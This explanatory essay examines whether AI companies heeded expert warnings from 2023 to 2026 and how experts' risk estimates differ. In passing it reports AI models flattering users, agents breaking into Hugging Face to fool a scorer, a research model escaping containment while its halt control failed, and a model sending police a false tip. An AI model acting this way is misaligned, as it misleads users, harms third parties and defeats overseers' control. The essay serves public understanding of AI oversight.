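Each problem needs a different remedy. A better reporting channel helps when a warning never reaches the chief executive, but not when the chief executive has read it and rejected it. Overruling an expert isn't always wrong, because experts disagree and a company can't follow all of them. Whether a company did too little about a warning depends on how large the danger is, so two people can agree on everything it did and still disagree about whether it listened.

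### Letters and resignations, 2023–2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked technical nuance, and that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later called better than GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months of the letter.

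Everyone in the industry knew about the letter, so developers overruled it rather than ignoring it. Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He said models back then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. This is a serious argument, but it addresses only part of the letter, whose signatories also wanted time for governments to set up regulators and audits.

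In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, so the heads of three leading laboratories knew of the warning. But it contained no specific requests to companies, which makes it hard to say what would count as ignoring it. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks before the end of the year and went on building more powerful models.

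Jan Leike was much more specific when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led the superintelligence control team, which never received anything close to its promised computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the resources it needed. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team, and its board created a safety committee. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when the company made it independent, with the authority to delay releases. That authority could become very important, but it didn't give safety researchers the computing power Leike had said they lacked.

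The following month, 13 people published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved none. They asked AI companies to end agreements that stop people criticising a company over risk, provide an anonymous way to reach the board and outside experts, foster a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

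OpenAI had already begun to meet the first request after a scandal over its exit agreements. In October 2024 it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. It did not adopt the fourth request, which was the hardest for any company to accept because it would let employees decide when to reveal confidential information.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off

The best-documented case of a developer overruling experts' warnings involves an ordinary product update. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and soon published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

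According to that account, the update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and done well in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The company gave the good user results more weight than the testers' vague complaint, and later called this the wrong decision.

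The New York Times later reported a stronger warning than the one OpenAI describes. It said the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the new model too eager to please and had opened a channel to discuss the problem. If so, the experts had identified the fault before the release, and OpenAI launched the model because the other measures looked good.

One of those measures was how much users liked the model, which is also roughly what a company competing for users wants to know. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals, and a monopolist could have made the same mistake. But the case shows how commercial pressure can defeat a warning without anyone deciding to put profit ahead of safety, because a numerical measure of a product's appeal can outweigh a safety concern based on a feeling.

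The experts did get OpenAI to change its rules, but only after the public had tried the faulty model. The new rules let the company block a launch based on testers' judgement, even when the numbers looked good.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that people had confided medical fears and relationship problems to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what it knew about them. OpenAI continued with the advertisements despite her objection, and says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

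Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't name a decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether the company ignored him. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause later that month, but nothing in his letter links his resignation to that decision.

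### Staff and chief executives call for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. A copy of the list of signatories made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them (24%) anonymous.

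The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask their employers to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

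Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief AI scientist. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It is therefore misleading to divide the field into experts who warn and executives who refuse to listen. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

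Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He criticised both companies and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of telling themselves that the technology is coming anyway. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

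*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he says AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he fears that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

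His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what employees have and what bank supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders monitor a company's pace but doesn't slow it.

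The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman and Musk publicly backed Amodei, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman also promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Hassabis, who had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined it, added his support, but none of the four leaders committed to slowing down alone.

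| Date | Warning | What developers did next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | Kept training | Overruled |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Signed it, published safety frameworks and kept building | Unclear, because it made no specific request |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike's resignation | OpenAI created a board committee but broke up his team | Acted on too little |
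| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | OpenAI met some of the requests | Acted on too little, by the signatories' standard |
| April 2025 | Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it and changed its launch rules | Overruled, then acted on |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig's resignation | OpenAI continued with advertising | Overruled |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma's resignation | Anthropic announced no change in response | Unclear, because he made no specific request |
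| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Answered in words at first |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation | Chief executives called for a slower pace, but releases continued | Acted on too little |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Rivals endorsed it, and OpenAI gave evaluators limited access | Acted on too little |

Every warning in the table was heard, but that is because unheard warnings seldom become public. There may have been one before the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI team had noticed misbehaving agents in late May, but it isn't clear whether senior people at the company were told.

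### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first big change that summer before Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had hurt anyone. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

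The delay was short, and Astra was on public sale by 9 September, 33 days later. OpenAI may have finished the safeguards quickly, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether they were adequate.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company promised better security for its research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more alignment research. Ten days later it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This didn't necessarily break its commitment, because the pause covered only certain kinds of training, but it shows how limited the pause was.

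On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and escaped its restricted training environment. OpenAI's emergency control for halting the model then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a broader pause than the previous one.

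During those 11 days, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can appear unpredictably as models improve.

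Some of this was in place by 18 November. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and constantly has its strongest models try to break the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

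These changes are substantive. A halt system that works within 35 seconds fixes a specific weakness that OpenAI discovered in September when it caused problems. But the company still writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. And although better containment makes each model safer to train, it doesn't slow the pace of training, which was the subject of the July and September warnings.

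OpenAI has been less thorough about outside evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models for deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the deals don't give them the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the deals fulfil the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. But it calls the deals a first phase, so it may still keep that pledge.

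### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic acted quickly on the one step it had promised. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay them. A month later it gave a METR team access to its offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

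Anthropic can require METR's six-person team to remove certain sensitive findings before publication, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has already used that power on METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up.

On 30 November Amodei announced something closer to a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. But Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model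 that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, which makes it more unusual than OpenAI's September pause. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which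 could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company acting alone can give up a good part of its lead and still barely delay the danger. How far a measure sets the company back is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves safety.

Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake. METR's staff inside the company may be able to settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish the answer.

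### The releases continued

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models after the autumn's warnings, although their leaders had endorsed a slower pace in September. By late October Google had released Gemini 4 models, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it limits access to Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, Sol, the same month.

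A release is weak evidence of the pace of development, because the company may have finished most of the work months earlier. Amodei's definition of pacing also allows progress to continue, so these releases don't make him a hypocrite. A published schedule with longer gaps between training runs, or a cap on computing power for capability research, would count as slowing down. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait come closest to such a schedule. The other companies that endorsed his call do not appear to have published one by early December.

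Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Events that autumn give his objection some support. The companies mostly made changes that each could make alone, such as to containment and evaluator access. Slowing the race would have required an agreement among them, and they had none.

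### Did warnings or accidents change their minds?

Nolan describes the summer's training pauses as partly a response to growing concern, including the July letter, but the companies give different reasons. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results when it announced its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Amodei gave two reasons, the attack and the speed of progress, and neither company credits a letter or a resignation.

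Companies have reasons not to give staff such credit, since admitting that a resignation changed their plans might encourage more resignations. The timing also suggests that staff had some influence. Altman discussed a joint pause with employees in the same week that Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of that meeting. But OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan, and this shortage may have made it more willing than usual to talk about slowing down.

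Experts probably had more effect in helping companies make sense of the accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, and executives might have treated it as an ordinary security failure if experts had not spent years warning about such behaviour. If that is right, the companies did listen, but only after something had gone wrong. That works only for dangers that cause small accidents before serious ones.

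The warning that slowed Astra was a test result that crossed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. The framework already specified what had to happen next, so nobody needed to resign or persuade 100 million people. But the company can rewrite the framework, as the leading developers did with their promises to pause.

Researchers also have influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for some safety practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates might name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Experts have more power over a company while it still hopes to employ them. Each resignation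 reduces that power and may make the remaining experts easier to overrule.

### What employees are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, according to the news site Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the story, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

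The threat didn't have to be carried out to keep people quiet. For years, few former OpenAI staff complained publicly, which could have been mistaken for contentment. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

People who stay face other pressures. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he sent board members a memo criticising its security. He says the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denies this and says he leaked information. But Hubinger and Marks were still working at Anthropic when they publicly supported much of what Coxon had said about it. That is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak freely, at least those senior enough to be hard to replace.

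The law now gives whistleblowers a little more protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

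California's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on how to train models, might not qualify. It also protects reports to officials and managers, but not posts on social media or interviews with journalists. This limit makes sense because a public post could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. But officials who receive a confidential report may lack the power to act on it, because much of what worries these employees is legal.

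Evaluators inside a company could fill part of the gap. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to talk directly to employees and follow the company's decisions about how to build its models. An engineer whose manager has dismissed a warning could then tell an independent person who understands the technology, without resigning or breaking a contract. How well this works will depend on whether the evaluators can publish what they hear.

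### A record made mostly of failures

The public record of warnings is a very biased sample. Someone who persuades a manager to delay a launch has no reason to resign, and confidentiality rules usually prevent them from telling anyone. Satisfied employees seldom write open letters. The July letter's list of signatories doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign.

The warnings that become public can give a misleading picture of how often a company listens to its experts. Suppose a company receives 100 internal warnings and acts on 90. If only one of those 90 becomes public, but five of the ten people it overruled speak out, outsiders hear of six warnings, five of them rejected, and conclude that the company ignores most of its experts.

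Suppose a second company acts on only ten of its 100 warnings, but its agreements are so strict and its staff so frightened that only one of the 90 people it overruled speaks out. Outsiders see five rejected warnings at the first company and one at the second, so the first looks worse even though it listens more. This is a reason not to rank developers by their resignations. Anthropic and OpenAI have had more public dissent than most of their competitors, which may reflect their staff's freedom to speak as much as how the companies treat warnings.

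The companies' own accounts have the opposite bias, because OpenAI chose which reforms to describe in November and Amodei chose which sacrifices to list. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more credible than most because the company was admitting a mistake, but a newspaper found a stronger warning than the company had described.

The record can show that developers overruled particular warnings, but not how often they do so. Company leaders have signed some of the warnings themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they work in 2026, so it is false that nobody at these companies is listening. There is much better evidence that companies find it easier to act on warnings about how they train a model than on warnings about how fast they develop AI.

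Outsiders would need to know how many warnings succeeded to estimate how often warnings fail. Embedded evaluators could publish, without naming anyone, how many serious safety objections staff raised before each training run and release, and how many of those objections led the company to delay or change its plans.

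## How far do experts agree, and what are companies' own warnings worth?

Surveys since 2023 suggest that most experts agree that the risks of AI deserve more work. But they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, when AI might be able to cause one, and whether developers should slow down. People who complain that AI developers ignore experts usually assume that the experts agree with each other.

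### What AI researchers said in 2023

The most quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey, led by the research group AI Impacts, of people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses. The researchers asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents giving it at least 10%.

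All of these can be true at once. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 37%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, the mean is 9%, and four of the ten give at least 10%. One journalist could write that the typical researcher sees a 95% chance of avoiding something like extinction, and another that four in ten see at least a 10% chance of it. Both would be right, but both would leave out that two of the ten see no risk and one puts it at 37%.

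Respondents' actual answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Those are nearly the same event, yet the forecasts are about 70 years apart. The difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction therefore means little when the estimates come from the same people.

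The researchers surveyed agreed much more about priorities, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 39% chose faster and 27% chose no change. A developer that refused to slow down in 2023 was therefore not going against most of the field, unless it also neglected safety research.

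### Did worried people answer more often?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that its questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey because he thought the questions assumed an existential-risk point of view.

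Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15% of the people contacted took part, and that hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction. She also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is right, all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then about 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least 5%, so the median would not change.

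Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed safety campaigners produced the result. But these respondents had barely considered the question, and for many of them 5% may have meant little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people they invited. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of them may have been thinking of a catastrophe.

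The two surveys conflict less than their organisers' argument suggests. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A question that allows only one worry measures what comes to mind first and doesn't measure how likely respondents think the other dangers are.

### Two pictures of what AI is

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated in public and still deserve work.

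Field found two clusters of answers. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved. Others saw AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, because only 21% of respondents knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the idea and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It may also reflect the fact that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. When Field gave respondents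 randomly chosen passages, including some that argue for taking the danger seriously, their opinions barely moved. One short passage is a modest test, but opinions would probably have moved a bit more if ignorance were the main cause.

### Forecasters and wider panels

More recent panels include people outside AI research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey (LEAP) of 339 experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Fewer than a quarter of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists. The rest worked in industry, economics or policy research.

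In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The experts considered a smaller disaster much more likely, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put that chance at 70%.

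Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Assuming that nobody added further safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, and at 16.6% for "competitive dynamics", the risk that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. A catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

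| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | An outcome as bad as extinction, once machines outdo people at every task | Median 5%, and 38% gave at least 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Their single biggest worry | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people in AI | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
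| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts from several fields | Catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

The last two panels' estimates differ more than they appear to. The institute's experts thought that a smaller disaster, if it happened at all, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that gives roughly a 15% chance of any such event by then. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single category of risk over about the same period, even though their threshold was a million deaths and the other panel's was 50. Part of the gap comes from averaging, since a few very high answers raise a mean but not a median. The Delphi experts were also counting damage that is hard to price, such as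 a collapse of democracy. People also tend to give higher totals when they consider dangers one by one, which is a good reason not to add up the 24 estimates.

Even professional survey designers make wording mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first results after readers noticed that it had misreported answers to one question as probabilities, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

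The experts' forecasts of timing also look slow. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at some point this century, the median expert in April and May 2026 expected this by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both surveys closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

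### Who is an expert on this?

No profession has expertise in every part of the argument. Machine-learning researchers know how training can go wrong, but have no special knowledge of whether a state would respond in time. Security engineers know more about why OpenAI's sandbox failed, and economists know more about why a company might underspend on a better one. A social scientist may be the best judge of whether people would hand decisions to machines and then fail to take back control.

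Forecasters have measurable track records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Nobody can yet tell which group was closer, and nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction.

People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that someone who thinks very capable AI is far off has less reason to become a safety leader. Similarly, someone who expects AI to kill everyone has less reason to spend a career making it more capable. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, while people in industry averaged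 3.6. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

The result of polling all these groups together would depend mostly on how many people from each group the organisers invited. It is more useful to ask each group about the part of the argument it knows, then check whether the answers fit together.

### The technical case against alarm

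Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, according to Field. He has argued for years that language models lack a working model of the physical world and can't really plan, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also says the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will give later systems safe objectives and improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines.

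Others agreed with him on the first point. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of 475 members in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But the survey predates the models of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents planned and carried out an attack over several days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems can't plan.

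LeCun's point about motives holds up better. METR found that the agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer, and nothing in its account suggests that they wanted power. The trouble is that they broke into another company's servers anyway. If systems can do serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, the absence of an urge to dominate is only partly reassuring. The disagreement then turns on whether engineers can set safe objectives before the systems become very powerful, and LeCun is far more confident of that than most safety researchers. (He has since co-founded a company to build the alternative he recommends, so he has a commercial stake too.)

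### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender have a different objection. In March 2023, they and two colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes the products sound cleverer than they are, distracts from harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and makes the machine seem responsible for its builders' choices.

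Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint after the chief executives' warnings of September 2026. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press, while militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The agency's report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggests that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare, data centres or hacking incidents. Hacking doesn't really belong on that list, because Amodei's essay that month gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down.

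The best evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms comes from experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. People who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. The answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected point the same way. After a year of headlines about extinction, 97% of the researchers named something else as their main worry.

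So the distraction charge looks weak as a claim about what people think. But Gebru and Bender were at least as concerned with what institutions do, and a survey experiment can't settle that. Legislators have limited time, so an hour a senator spends with a chief executive discussing rogue superintelligence leaves less for working conditions. California did address both kinds of harm in the autumn of 2025, passing a law on companion chatbots within weeks of its law on frontier models. That is only one state, though. A proper test would compare the bills, hearings and research money that each kind of harm received before and after 2023.

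### Are the companies advertising?

Company leaders have given some of the most alarming warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10–25%, and Altman, who said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Critics suspect that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch. The Associated Press noted that the September warnings came just before the midterm elections and while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day. AI companies update their products so often that the coincidence proves little. President Trump went further, dismissing talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX"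 meant to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump and Sacks have interests of their own, as AI investment has been driving much of America's economic growth.

Advertising alone doesn't seem to explain the companies' warnings, because some of them are unlikely to attract customers. OpenAI has admitted that its emergency control for halting a model failed, and Anthropic has admitted that a small Claude model sent a false murder tip to the police. Other warnings do make the products sound impressive. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, it was also telling customers that Mythos was very capable.

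Altman made his remark about the greatest threat in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, so he didn't invent the worry to sell ChatGPT. He may well have reasons besides worry for repeating such warnings now.

### Whom would the rules hurt?

The capture charge is that large developers ask for rules to burden their competitors. It is easier to test than the marketing charge, because one can check who bears the costs of each rule.

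| Rule that a leading developer has supported | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
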